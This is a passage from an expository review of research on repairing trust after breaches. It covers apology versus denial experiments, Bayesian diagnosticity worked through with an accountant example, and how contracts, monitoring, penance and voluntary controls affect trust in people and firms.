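People who pass money to a partner in a game may be acting on calculation rather than trust. Participants in *Promises and lies* passed significantly less often in the final round, which the experimenters announced, than in the round before. By then the partner had returned $9 four times in a row, and he had promised some participants that he would do so again in the last round. Participants who had come to believe in his honesty had little reason to hold back, but those who thought he was only protecting his future earnings had a good reason, since there would be none after that round. The result is consistent with Hardin's account, on which trust should weaken when a relationship is about to end. It is harder to explain if the record had restored participants' faith in the partner's character.

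Participants' opinions of the partner recovered less than their willingness to pass. After the game they rated his trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability on seven-point scales. Those who had received no messages gave him an average of 3.5, below the midpoint, after five consecutive fair returns. Those who had received only a promise gave him an average of 4.8, although by round 6 the two groups were passing at similar rates. The promise group seems to have given him credit for keeping his word. Participants who had been lied to and received no later message gave him an average of 2.2.

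Other evidence suggests that participants weren't only calculating their likely payoff when they passed. They rated their trust in the partner after each decision, and only 24 of the 262 ever reported more trust in a round when they took money than in one when they passed. Messages cost the partner nothing, so a player who thought they carried no information would have ignored them, yet both the lies and the promise had large effects. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a calculating player could treat a lie as a clue to what the partner would do next.

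The philosopher Becker made a more general version of the objection to accounts like Hardin's, arguing that the trust they describe is no different from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book that Hardin edited, answers that people often have knowledge or power without trust. If I hold a gun to your head, I can be almost certain that you will do as I say, but I am not trusting you. The example shows that confident prediction isn't sufficient for trust, but not that a belief about someone's interests is sufficient, which Baier would deny.

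A defender of the record view has a better reply. Nobody can observe another person's values, and conduct is the only evidence of them, so anyone who wants proof of good values instead of good conduct is asking for something that doesn't exist. This is slightly too strong, since people also judge values by what someone says, whom that person associates with and what others report. But words depend on conduct for their credibility, which is why a promise is less convincing after a lie.

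If conduct matters as evidence of values, though, some conduct is much better evidence than other conduct. Each time the partner returned $9, he gave up money he could have kept, and in the last round he had no future rounds to gain from. An accountant has few chances to give similar evidence if a second firm reviews all her returns. But if she finds an old mistake that earned her too large a fee, one the client would never have noticed, and sends him the difference, he learns more about her honesty than he would from another year of reviewed returns.

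## The view that the remedy must match the kind of breach

An accountant who returns money she could have kept gives her client good evidence that she is honest, but none that she knows the tax code. The third view of trust repair builds on this distinction between honesty and skill. Its supporters think a good record repairs trust when people doubt a party's skill, but does much less when they doubt its principles, because one good act reveals more about skill than about honesty.

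### Why one lie can outweigh years of honesty

In 1979 the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed a model of how people infer someone's traits from her behaviour. As Kim and colleagues explain it, people assume that a trait restricts behaviour at only one end of the scale. They think a skilled person may do well or badly, depending on her effort and the task's difficulty, but an unskilled person cannot do well. So they treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it.

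People judge honesty the other way around. They assume that an honest person will not cheat under any circumstances, while a dishonest person may cheat or behave well, depending on what she could gain and whether anyone is watching. One dishonest act is therefore much stronger evidence of a person's character than one honest act. A baseball player who has hit one home run has shown that he can do it, even if he strikes out afterwards. But people still see a bookkeeper who has embezzled once as an embezzler, even if she takes nothing more for years.

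Researchers use the word diagnosticity for how strongly one act shifts an observer's belief about the actor's character or skill. Suppose a client thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that his accountant is honest, or odds of 9 to 1. He believes that a dishonest accountant would falsify any given return with probability 0.30, and an honest one with probability 0.01. He then finds that his accountant has falsified one. A dishonest accountant is 30 times as likely to do this, so he should divide the odds by 30 under Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence). The odds fall to 9 to 30, a 23 per cent chance that she is honest.

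Each honest return after that raises the odds, but not by much. An honest accountant files one with probability 0.99 and a dishonest one with probability 0.70, so the client should multiply the odds by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.41. The number of honest returns it takes to cancel the breach is:

n = ln(0.30/0.01) / ln(0.99/0.70) ≈ 9.8

At one return a year, the client would need about ten years to become as confident as he was before.

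Now suppose a second firm starts to review the accountant's returns. Even a dishonest accountant would then have less opportunity to cheat, and would file an honest return with probability 0.97 instead of 0.70. Honest returns are then weak evidence of her honesty, because almost any accountant would file them. After ten of them, the client's confidence that she is honest rises only from 23 to 27 per cent.

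A failure of skill is much easier to make up for. Suppose an incompetent accountant gets 60 per cent of difficult returns wrong and a competent one gets 20 per cent wrong. One wrong return lowers a client's confidence that the accountant is competent from 90 to 75 per cent, and two correct ones then raise it to 92 per cent.

| What the client doubts | The breach divides the odds by | Each good return multiplies them by | Good returns needed |
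|---|---|---|---|
| Her skill | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Her honesty | 30 | 1.41 | 10 |
| Her honesty, while another firm reviews her work | 30 | 1.02 | 167 |

Different probabilities would change the result. If an honest accountant would return an overpayment with probability 0.95 and a dishonest one with probability 0.10, two such acts would outweigh the falsified return. Some failures of skill, meanwhile, are hard to make up for. If a competent accountant sends a return to the wrong office once in a thousand times and an incompetent one does so three times in a hundred, it takes about 116 correctly addressed returns to cancel one mistake. The kind of breach is therefore only a rough guide to how many good acts are needed to repair trust. That number depends more on how differently good and bad accountants would behave in the same situation.

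If the client believed that honest people *never* falsify returns, a single false return would prove to him that the accountant was dishonest, and no number of honest ones would restore his confidence. The calculation also assumes that people do not change. A client who thinks his accountant may have reformed should recover his trust faster, which fits Haselhuhn and colleagues' finding that people who believe character can change are quicker to trust again.

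### Apologising for ignorance and for dishonesty

Kim and colleagues used the model to explain why earlier research gave conflicting advice about whether to apologise or deny. In one experiment they cite, people watched a mock debate in which one political candidate accused another of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes, and seemed more honest, when he denied the charge than when he apologised. Yet in Bottom and colleagues' game, an admission worked better than a denial when the breach came early.

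Someone who apologises admits guilt but also signals that she intends to do better, while someone who denies guilt does neither. Kim and colleagues predicted that an apology would work better than a denial after a competence violation, because one failure proves little about competence and people can believe that she will improve. They expected denial to work better after an integrity violation, because admitting guilt would prove her dishonest and no promise of honesty could undo that.

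In their first experiment, 200 business students played a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had understated a client's capital gains in her last job, either because she did not know the tax code or on purpose. The recruiter had no proof. The applicant either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics. The students then rated her on seven-point scales, where higher numbers mean more trust.

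| Accusation | Her response | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to take risks with her | Willingness to hire her | Responsibilities they would give her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 3.30 | 4.56 | 3.04 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 3.28 | 4.22 | 3.04 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.08 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 3.65 | 4.45 | 3.55 |

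The prediction is that the effect of the response depends on the accusation, which is called an interaction. Kim and colleagues measured it with a standardised coefficient, beta, which is zero if apologising has the same effect after both accusations. Beta was 0.44 for perceived integrity, 0.20 for hiring and 0.14 for responsibilities. They found no significant interaction for perceived competence or for the general willingness to take risks.

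How the applicant responded affected hiring and responsibilities mainly when she was accused of dishonesty. Students were clearly less willing to hire an applicant who admitted falsifying a return than one who denied it. When the accusation was ignorance, an apology raised willingness to hire by only a third of a point and did not change the responsibilities she would get. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that admitting dishonesty does harm than that apologising for ignorance helps.

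When the applicant apologised for her ignorance, students rated her integrity about a point higher than when she denied the charge, perhaps because she had owned up to a mistake. They thought her hardly more competent, although on Kim and colleagues' account the apology should reassure people that she will be competent in future. A statistical analysis showed that differences in perceived integrity could account for the whole interaction in hiring and responsibilities. So even after a competence violation, people may respond to an apology mainly because of what it reveals about someone's principles.

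That doesn't mean they need to share those principles. On the integrity scale, students rated whether they liked the applicant's values, whether sound principles guided her behaviour and whether she had a great deal of integrity. A student could rate her highly on all three because they shared her values or just because they found them acceptable, and the scale cannot distinguish between these reasons.

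### How a breach spreads, and how far words repair it

Before the main experiments, Kim and colleagues asked 71 other students to rate the applicant just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her response. Each accusation lowered ratings of both her competence and her integrity. The accusation of ignorance lowered competence from 5.64 to 2.68 and integrity from 5.32 to 3.51. The accusation of dishonesty lowered integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 and competence from 5.57 to 3.68.

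This result is a problem for any theory that sorts breaches into two kinds, and it conflicts with Sitkin and Roth's idea that a failure at one task leaves the rest of trust roughly intact. However, Kim and colleagues suggest that students may have marked her down on both because the film stopped right after the accusation and left them expecting more bad news. The ratings in the main experiment support this explanation, since after she had responded to the accusation of dishonesty, students rated her competence at least as highly as the pilot group had before hearing any accusation.

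Comparing the two groups also shows roughly how much a response can repair trust, although the groups were made up of different students. In one group, willingness to hire fell from 4.84 to 2.00 after the accusation of dishonesty. In the other, it was 4.45 among students who heard a denial and 3.57 among those who heard an apology. Most of the ratings were higher than just after the accusation but lower than before it, and Kim and colleagues conclude that neither response fully repaired trust.

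### When the truth comes out

If denial works so well against a charge of dishonesty, guilty people have a reason to lie. In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the facts come out later. Another 444 students watched the same interviews, then read in a memo that the state accountancy board had investigated the applicant and found her guilty or innocent.

| Accusation and finding | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Willingness to hire after apology | Willingness to hire after denial |
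|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

The original interaction remained, with betas of 0.32 for perceived integrity, 0.19 for willingness to take risks, 0.10 for hiring and 0.09 for responsibilities. The students knew by then whether she was guilty, so an apology or denial must do more than change people's estimate of guilt. But for hiring, whether her response had been true mattered more, with a beta of 0.30 in absolute value. Telling a guilty applicant to deny dishonesty would therefore be bad advice if the board was likely to find out.

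An applicant who falsely denied ignorance turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. Students rated her integrity at 2.62, about the same as someone who had cheated on purpose. The board's ruling may have contributed to this, because it used the word "malfeasance" whatever the accusation had been, and that word usually implies deliberate wrongdoing. About a quarter of the students also made at least one mistake when asked about what they had just watched and read.

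When the applicant really had cheated, lying about it made no difference to her rated integrity, which was 2.63 if she had apologised and 2.72 if she had denied it. Kim and colleagues call it irrational that people penalise false denials of dishonesty so little, and suggest that managers should do more to reward honesty. But the result is unsurprising under the model. If students had already concluded from the falsified return that she was dishonest, they would expect her to lie to protect herself and would learn little more about her when she did.

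Hiring is a major exception to the claim that lying did the cheat little harm. Students were 1.25 points less willing to hire a cheat who had lied than one who had confessed, though they thought equally badly of both. They may have wanted to punish the lie, or thought that a cheat who confesses is easier to manage. Either way, people can regain some willingness to deal with someone they still think lacks integrity.

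Students' ratings of integrity also depended heavily on the explanation given for the same faulty return. They gave 4.60 to an applicant who was guilty of ignorance and had apologised. They gave only 3.39 to an applicant who had apologised for cheating and whom the board then cleared. An accountant who has cheated therefore has good reason to claim ignorance. The second case is strange, however, since students had to make sense of someone who had confessed to a fraud she never committed.

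### Refusing to comment

An accused party can also refuse to confirm or deny the charge. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) called this reticence in *Silence Speaks Volumes* and tested it against apology and denial. People may have legitimate reasons for reticence, such as a duty of confidentiality or an ongoing investigation.

Ferrin and colleagues expected reticence to do as badly as the worse of the other two responses, admission and denial, whichever that was. After an accusation of dishonesty, reticence should do better than admission and worse than denial if people suspend judgment when asked to. Ferrin and colleagues argue that people don't, drawing on work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. His experiments favoured Spinoza's view that people believe a claim in the act of understanding it, and reject it afterwards only if they have the time and motivation. Descartes had thought that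 people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, a recruiter's accusation is already part of what people believe about the applicant, and a refusal to comment gives them no reason to discard it.

They tested this with 102 graduate students in the western United States, using the same kind of interview, and with 241 undergraduates in Singapore, using a different story. In the Singapore study, a chief executive had asked his staff to take a pay cut averaging 10 per cent and promised to give up preferred stock worth about a tenth of his own pay. The news later reported that he had received the stock anyway, because the company had no legal power to take it back. Some students read that he had known this when he made the promise, and others read that he had not.

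When the charge was incompetence, reticence did badly in both studies. American students rated the applicant's integrity at 4.98 if she apologised, 4.21 if she denied the charge and 4.17 if she would not comment. The chief executive's ratings were 4.70, 3.99 and 3.60. When the charge was dishonesty, the evidence was more mixed. The applicant's integrity was rated 4.41 after a denial, 3.57 after reticence and 2.22 after an apology, as one would expect if people partly suspended judgment when she would not comment. The chief executive's ratings, in the same order, were 2.81, 2.49 and 2.27, but the difference between denial and reticence could easily have been due to chance.

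The advantage of denying dishonesty shrank from about two points with the job applicant to half a point with the chief executive. Perhaps his denial was harder to believe, since he claimed that employee representatives had misrepresented a payment that the company's records could presumably confirm. The Singapore students also rated his reticence slightly above the midpoint on a scale measuring how legitimate and appropriate it was. They seem to have accepted his right not to answer but still held the refusal against him.

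Ferrin and colleagues found again that the best response depends on the kind of breach, but several of their comparisons are weak because they rely on one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the expected direction. They also found this pattern only for perceived integrity. Neither of their studies showed it for perceived competence, and neither did the two 2004 experiments. The response did affect perceived competence in the second 2004 experiment, but the effect depended on whether the response turned out to be true. Together, the four experiments provide good evidence that the kind of breach determines whether an apology or a denial does more for perceived integrity, but no evidence that the same holds for perceived competence.

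### Whether the cause will recur

Dividing breaches into competence and integrity may be too simple. Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, base their account on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people explain outcomes. It concerns three features of the cause of a bad outcome:

- **Locus** is whether the cause lies in the person or in her circumstances.
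- **Controllability** is whether she could have done anything about it.
- **Stability** is whether the cause is likely to last.

If the accountant's software dropped a line from the return, the cause lay outside her. If she did not know the tax code, the cause lay in her and was under her control, because she could have studied. That cause is temporary, since it will disappear once she learns the code. If she has no aptitude for numbers, that is also a failure of competence, but a stable one, and a promise to study would not reassure her client. Dishonesty can also be stable or unstable. She may falsify returns whenever she can get away with it, or she may have done it once, when she was desperate to pay off a debt.

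In *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021) tested an account that explains trust repair mainly by how stable the victim thinks the cause of the breach is. According to this account, when the party at fault voluntarily tries to put things right, the victim comes to think the cause is less likely to recur, and so sees that party as fairer and trusts it more. Two experiments supported this sequence for extensive apologies, and they also reported support for it when the party at fault offered compensation or made structural changes.

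On this account, people find dishonesty harder to forgive than ignorance because they think ignorance can be cured but usually see dishonesty as permanent. The remedy should therefore match what people believe caused the breach. If the accountant cheated because of gambling debts, evidence that she has stopped gambling might reassure her client more than several honest returns would. He might not need to share her values, as long as he thinks the reason for the breach is gone.

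### Words instead of performance

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no participant in Kim and colleagues' or Ferrin and colleagues' experiments saw the accused party do the job again. The experiments compared what the accused said after a breach, so they do not test this view's most important claim, that later good performance repairs trust after a competence violation but not after an integrity violation. Schweitzer and colleagues' game came closer, because participants who had been lied to learned less from their partner's later good conduct, as the model predicts. But keeping someone else's money isn't a failure of skill, so the game had no competence violation for comparison. A direct test would show two groups the same faulty tax return, attribute it to ignorance for one group and dishonesty for the other, and then show both groups ten correct returns from the same accountant.

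The participants were also students judging a stranger on film or in the news. Kim and colleagues see no reason why the pattern should differ in longer relationships, but they note that in Bottom and colleagues' game, denial worked better than admission when the breach came after a long period of cooperation. A client who has had ten years of good returns from his accountant also has much more evidence to weigh against a bad one. He might find it easier to believe that she made a mistake, or he might feel more betrayed if he concluded that she did it on purpose.

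Ferrin and Kim worked with the same two colleagues in 2004 and 2007, so their second paper was not an independent replication. A different group tested part of the pattern in *Denial and Empathy* (2019). 240 students read a story in which they were an accountant who discovered that their boss had done something dishonest and confronted him. The boss either apologised or denied it, and either showed that he understood their anger or did not.

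Overall, denial repaired trust no better than apology. Students did rate the boss's integrity higher when he combined denial with empathy than when he denied the offence without it. When the student had lost a promotion through the dishonesty, denial also made students more willing to take risks with the boss than an apology did, but there was no significant difference when the whole department had lost its bonuses. The story described the boss committing the offence, whereas students in Kim and colleagues' first experiment heard only an unproven accusation, which may be why denial did worse here. In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, too, denying dishonesty barely raised the applicant's integrity rating once the board had found her guilty. Students rated the boss's integrity at an average of 2.30 out of 7 when he showed empathy and 1.75 when he didn't, so they thought him dishonest in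 both cases.

A recent review, *Employee trust repair* (Kähkönen, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2021), covers 20 years of empirical studies on employees alone, and another, by Sharma and colleagues, covers four decades of work on trust repair in general. Yet *Employee trust-repair practices*, a later paper that developed a questionnaire on the subject, describes the theory as well developed but says that a comprehensive understanding of what works "remains elusive". One reason may be that researchers have mostly studied each tactic by itself, as Sharma notes in the dissertation *Can You Put Humpty Together Again?* The dissertation also describes the popular claim that broken trust can never fully mend as more philosophical than empirical.

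Studying tactics separately is a particular problem for the idea of matching remedies to breaches, because real breaches often raise doubts about both skill and principle, as the accusations in Kim and colleagues' pilot study did. *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) compared six ways of restoring trust and concluded that organisations cannot rely on any one of them. After an oil spill, for example, the public may suspect that a company was both careless about safety and dishonest about the damage. Better equipment would address only the first suspicion.

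## Whether rules, contracts and monitoring restore trust or only cooperation

An oil company that the public suspects of lying about a spill can let outside inspectors check its reports. Inspection gives its managers less opportunity to lie, whatever their values. Contracts and formal rules work in much the same way, which makes them a good test of the three views. If Sitkin and Roth are right, such measures should restore cooperation but leave trust low, because they give no reason to think the other side's values have changed. On the record view, trust should grow as good conduct accumulates, though more slowly when the conduct is forced. If the remedy must match the breach, controls should help more when people doubt a party's skill than when they doubt its honesty.

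### Taking a contract away

One way to find out whether a contract has produced trust is to remove it and see what people do. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) did this in an experiment that Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* summarises. One player had $8 and could keep it or hand it to a second player. Handing it over tripled it to $24, and the second player could then split the money evenly or keep $20 and return $4. A first player who cared only about money should have handed it over if she saw at least a 50% chance of an even split.

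The game lasted four rounds. Some first players learned that the second player had chosen a binding contract, then learned after two rounds that he had rejected it. Others played all four rounds without contracts.

| | Handed over the money at the start | Handed it over in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding contract, then none | 100% | About 40% |
| No contract at any point | About 86% | No decline |

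Malhotra and Murnighan think that people credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour, and so learned little about the partner. Reviewed tax returns reveal little about an accountant's honesty for the same reason. But their explanation can't be complete. If the first players had learned nothing from two rounds under contract, about 86 per cent of them should have handed over the money, as people starting without a contract did.

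Something must have made them more suspicious than complete strangers. The refusal itself could account for much of the fall, because a partner who has accepted a contract twice and now refuses one may well be planning to keep the money. Contracts may also lead people to treat a relationship as a business matter rather than an ethical one, as Tenbrunsel and Messick have argued about control systems in general. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Nobody had broken trust before the contract appeared, so the experiment shows how contracts interfere with building trust and only indirectly how they affect repairing it.

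The researchers recommend non-binding contracts, such as spoken promises. Under these, each side knows what to expect but is still free to cheat, so a party that keeps its word gets credit for doing so. This fits the results of *Promises and lies*, where a partner who kept a promise to share got better ratings than one who shared without promising.

### Monitoring and misplaced trust

People don't always discount good behaviour by someone they monitor. In 1958 Strickland asked participants to supervise two fictitious subordinates who did similar work, and found that they had less trust in the subordinate they had monitored more. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) found something close to the opposite when both sides were real people playing for money.

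In the first of four studies, 182 participants played a repeated trust game in pairs. In each round the first player could pass up to five points, which quadrupled, and the second player decided how many to return. The first player learned how many the second had returned only if the round was monitored. Some second players knew in advance which rounds would be monitored.

Across the studies, second players who knew which rounds were monitored returned points in those rounds and exploited the first player in the rest. First players didn't anticipate this. They took the good behaviour they saw as a sign of good character, so they passed points in the unmonitored rounds and lost them. Monitoring did raise trust in these studies, even by a demanding measure that counted only the risks people took when they couldn't check.

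The result may differ from the contract experiment's because the constraint was less visible. Nobody can mistake compliance with a binding contract for kindness, because the contract leaves the other player no choice, whereas a monitored player still chooses. An observer who sees him choose well may not ask whether he would have done so unobserved.

This result counts against the claim that people will not trust someone because of good performance under controls. But it gives little support to the record view, because the record restored people's confidence in partners who did not deserve it. A client could make the same mistake about an accountant who knows which returns a second firm will review.

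### Disputes between firms

Real contracts are more complex than laboratory ones and contain many clauses with different purposes. In *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) studied 102 disputes between firms at different stages of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and its supplier. One Western European law firm handled all the disputes between 1991 and 2005. Its files ran to more than 150,000 pages and included the contracts and the letters and emails the firms exchanged during the disputes.

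The researchers started from eight standard kinds of clause and asked legal experts to check how they had sorted them. In the end they counted six:

- **Control clauses** protect a firm against its partner. The four kinds covered confidentiality, the use of proprietary information after the contract ended, termination, and lawsuits.
- **Coordination clauses** help the two firms to work together. The two kinds required regular written reports and prompt notice of any departure from the agreement.

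The researchers left arbitration and the right to audit the partner's records out of the main analysis because the experts were not sure that either belonged in the category earlier research had given it. The audit right is the clause closest to monitoring, but a second analysis with all eight clauses gave similar results.

To measure trust, two coders read 2,293 messages, a count that includes 132 cases in which a firm did not reply. They marked a message as showing competence-based trust if it praised the partner's skill or experience ("Usually you deliver it on time"), and goodwill-based trust if it credited the partner with benevolence or integrity ("So far, you have been fair and honest"). Each dispute's two scores were the shares of its messages that showed each kind of trust, which averaged 26 per cent for competence-based trust and 22 per cent for goodwill-based trust. In 29 of the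 102 disputes, the firms indicated that they wanted to keep working together.

| Each additional clause | Messages showing goodwill-based trust | Messages showing competence-based trust | Willingness to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 points lower | 6 points higher | Lower |
| Coordination | No reliable change | 17 points higher | Higher |

By this estimate, the goodwill score would be 20 points lower for a contract with all four control clauses than for one with none, a difference nearly as large as the average score. That fits the stronger version of Sitkin and Roth's theory, in which rules make suspicion worse. Firms with more control clauses were also less willing to continue, which fits less well with the idea that controls at least restore cooperation. This effect largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for goodwill-based trust, which suggests that lower goodwill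 was the main reason for it.

Coordination clauses are harder for the values view to explain. They made firms more likely to continue working together, apparently by making each look more competent to the other, without reliably changing what either thought of the other's intentions. Malhotra and Lumineau give the example of a South Asian executive who deals with American firms only if they agree by contract to send each new project manager on the drive from the airport to his factory. The 18-kilometre drive takes three hours, and he says managers who haven't made it blame every delay on his company's incompetence. A clause like this prevents this misunderstanding without relying on either side's values.

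It is less obvious why control clauses should make a partner look competent. The researchers suggest that firms with less to gain from cheating put more effort into the work, or that negotiating the clauses clarifies what each side expects.

This study is the best evidence on real relationships, but the firms had not adopted the clauses as a remedy for a breach. Nearly all of the clauses, including 96 per cent of the control clauses, were in the contract from the beginning. Firms may also have asked for more control clauses when they were already suspicious of a partner. The researchers took account of earlier dealings between the firms, and their results held when they excluded every pair that had worked together before. But a firm can be suspicious of a partner it has never dealt with, for instance because of the partner's reputation.

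The evidence that control clauses do harm is also weaker than the table suggests. Their simple correlations with goodwill-based trust (−0.17) and willingness to continue (−0.14) were not statistically significant. These two effects appear only after adjusting for other features of the disputes, whereas the other effects in the table also show up as simple correlations. The researchers relied partly on the same messages to judge both goodwill and willingness to continue, so a friendly letter could raise both, which may be one reason the two had a correlation of 0.79. Every case in the sample had also reached a lawyer, and Malhotra and Lumineau note that the contracts best at preventing disputes may not be the best ones to have once a dispute has begun.

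Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, however, found that contracts support trust between firms, according to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, argues that such differing findings need not conflict, because researchers have studied different functions of contracts and have often treated distrust as simply low trust. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) show that trust and contract enforcement can reinforce each other. In their account, people's initial beliefs determine which of several self-sustaining patterns of behaviour they settle into. If so, better enforcement may help least just after a breach, when those beliefs are most pessimistic.

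### Penance and regulation

The clauses in these contracts bound both firms from the start. After a breach, the party at fault can also punish itself or accept limits on its future actions. In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) call these responses penance and regulation, and test both in four experiments.

According to *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a summary from the University of Southern California, two of the experiments used a game in which a virtual partner suddenly kept all the money the two players had earned by cooperating. The other two involved a chief executive, much like the one in the Singapore study of reticence, who asked his staff to take a pay cut and then broke his promise to make his own sacrifice.

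Penance and regulation both repaired trust to the extent that people took them as signs of repentance, meaning that the party at fault regretted what it did and was determined to act differently. In the fourth experiment, apologies repaired trust in the same way, although they required much less of the party at fault.

The finding counts against the idea that people only want assurance about future performance. If regulation restored trust simply by making another breach less likely, it should have worked even for someone who seemed unrepentant. However, the evidence that repentance was the cause is weaker than the evidence that the responses helped. People who had started to trust the chief executive again for another reason may also have been more inclined to believe he was sorry.

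Repentance shows only that the party at fault now accepts the principle it broke. Accepting that principle is a matter of integrity, and is much less than sharing the other party's values.

In one of the experiments, people learned more from signs of repentance after a competence violation than after an integrity violation. The diagnosticity model predicts this, since someone already thought dishonest could be faking remorse. This limits how much penance can help after dishonesty, when the party at fault most needs a convincing signal.

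In some cases, preventive measures and promises of money were less effective than a convincing apology, but they were effective when combined with one. This is consistent with Bottom and colleagues' finding on amends, because the partner in their study apologised to everyone first.

### Volunteering for control

Peter Kim, one of the researchers, gives the example of Anthony Weiner, who resigned from the United States Congress over a sexting scandal. Kim thinks the resignation could not restore trust because Weiner had so clearly been forced into it, and that it would have been far more effective if people had seen it as self-punishment. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) tested this idea directly in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*.

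The term "hostage posting" comes from economics. Someone posts a hostage by putting up something valuable, such as a deposit, that she will lose if she cheats. This reduces her incentive to cheat whether she offered the deposit or others demanded it. If the incentive were all that mattered, the deposit would reassure people equally in both cases.

In the first experiment, participants read a real newspaper article about an incident that a well-known maker of musical instruments had caused. They then read that the company had accepted monitoring and penalties for any future dishonesty. Half read that the company had volunteered for this, and half that it had agreed after its stakeholders demanded it. The questions about trustworthiness dealt mainly with integrity, including whether the company was honest and felt regret.

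In this experiment and a second one, volunteering for monitoring and penalties raised the company's perceived trustworthiness, while accepting them under pressure did not. In a third experiment, volunteering also affected what people did when their own interests were at stake. Since the monitoring and penalties were identical, the difference must have come from what people inferred about the company from its offer. Nakayachi and Watabe think the offer is a sign of competence as well as good intentions, because a company that expected to fail again would not risk the penalty.

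Participants in the first experiment rated the company's trustworthiness only after reading about its response. The result therefore shows that voluntary controls work better than imposed ones, but it does not show that trust returned to its level before the incident.

Two other examples in the paper are suggestive. After a cow in Japan tested positive for BSE (mad cow disease), the government greatly tightened beef inspections, but many consumers went on avoiding beef for a long time. They may have distrusted the producers or just feared the disease. In a 1993 questionnaire study by Paul Slovic, the only proposed event that substantially raised trust in a nuclear power plant was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Promising critics that much power is much riskier for an unsafe plant than for a safe one.

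### Two companies after a scandal

When a whole company has misbehaved, its employees also have to live under whatever controls it adopts, and it is less clear who should repent. *Heads will roll!* (Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a board responded to a chief executive's misconduct either by dismissing him or by having him apologise and do penance. Both responses affected trust in the company as well as in him. Perceived repentance helped explain the effect on trust in him, but not the effect on trust in the company.

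Siemens, the German engineering company, had to regain trust after a bribery scandal. Eberl, Geiger and Asslander (2015), in *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations*, found that the company's stricter rules had mixed effects. Outsiders saw the rules as a credible signal that Siemens was serious about preventing more bribery. Employees were dissatisfied with the rules because they were hard to apply in everyday work.

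The rules changed performance directly, by limiting what staff could do. The decision to adopt them also gave outsiders evidence about the values of the people now in charge. But an employee who had never bribed anyone would have seen that decision as a sign of suspicion, since the company was now treating her as a possible offender.

The outsiders' reaction is hard to interpret. The case study judged trust from how people inside and outside the company responded, not from ratings before and after the new rules. Prosecutors were also investigating Siemens, so its reforms were not purely voluntary. A customer may have been counting on the prosecutors, which in Baier's terms would be reliance without trust.

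*Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) examined a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. The steps assessed included an open investigation, accurate explanations, apologies, penance and reforms to the company's systems. The reforms did most to change performance, because they made it harder to falsify data again. The apologies and penance mainly signalled changed values. The investigation helped somewhat with both performance and values, since a company has to find out what went wrong before it can fix it, and publishing embarrassing findings shows some commitment to honesty.

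This was also a case study of a single company and relied on accounts of how the company's stakeholders responded. It can show how the steps fitted together but not how much each contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a similar company that reformed its systems but never apologised.

### When a control is evidence of values

These findings conflict less if one separates the decision to accept a control from good conduct under it. The client who found a falsified return now sees a 23 per cent chance that his accountant is honest. Suppose that 60 per cent of honest accountants in this position would offer to pay another firm to review their work, but only 10 per cent of dishonest ones would. Her offer would multiply the odds that she is honest by six, raising the probability to 64 per cent. Ten correct returns under review would then raise it only to 69 per cent. If the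 licensing board ordered the review instead, both honest and dishonest accountants would have to accept it, so the order would leave the probability at 23 per cent.

On this account, a control is evidence of values when the party at fault could have refused it and a dishonest party would have had more to lose from it. An accountant who offers a review the day before the board would have ordered one gives up very little, so the offer is weak evidence. If clients come to expect the offer from everyone, dishonest accountants will make it too, and it will no longer be evidence of values.

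A control substitutes for trust when others impose it, or when it covers so much that the party at fault has no chance to behave well by choice. The client can then deal safely with his accountant, perhaps for years, but he has little reason to think better of her. He may even think worse of her if the contract keeps reminding him of what she might do.

The design of a control also affects what people can learn from it. If the accountant knows which returns the second firm will review, her client can conclude almost nothing about the others. If the firm picks one return in three at random and tells her only afterwards, the client can treat the reviewed returns as a fair sample of the rest. To learn how she would behave without checks, he would eventually have to stop them.

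## Whether values or performance count for more when both are measured

A client who stops the reviews has to judge his accountant by the quality of her returns and his impression of her character. Experiments on trust repair have seldom given people separate evidence on each, so they provide little information about how people weigh the two. Researchers who study public reactions to risk have compared them more often, because the public depends on regulators and companies to manage hazards that few people can assess for themselves.

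### Trusting people who want the same things

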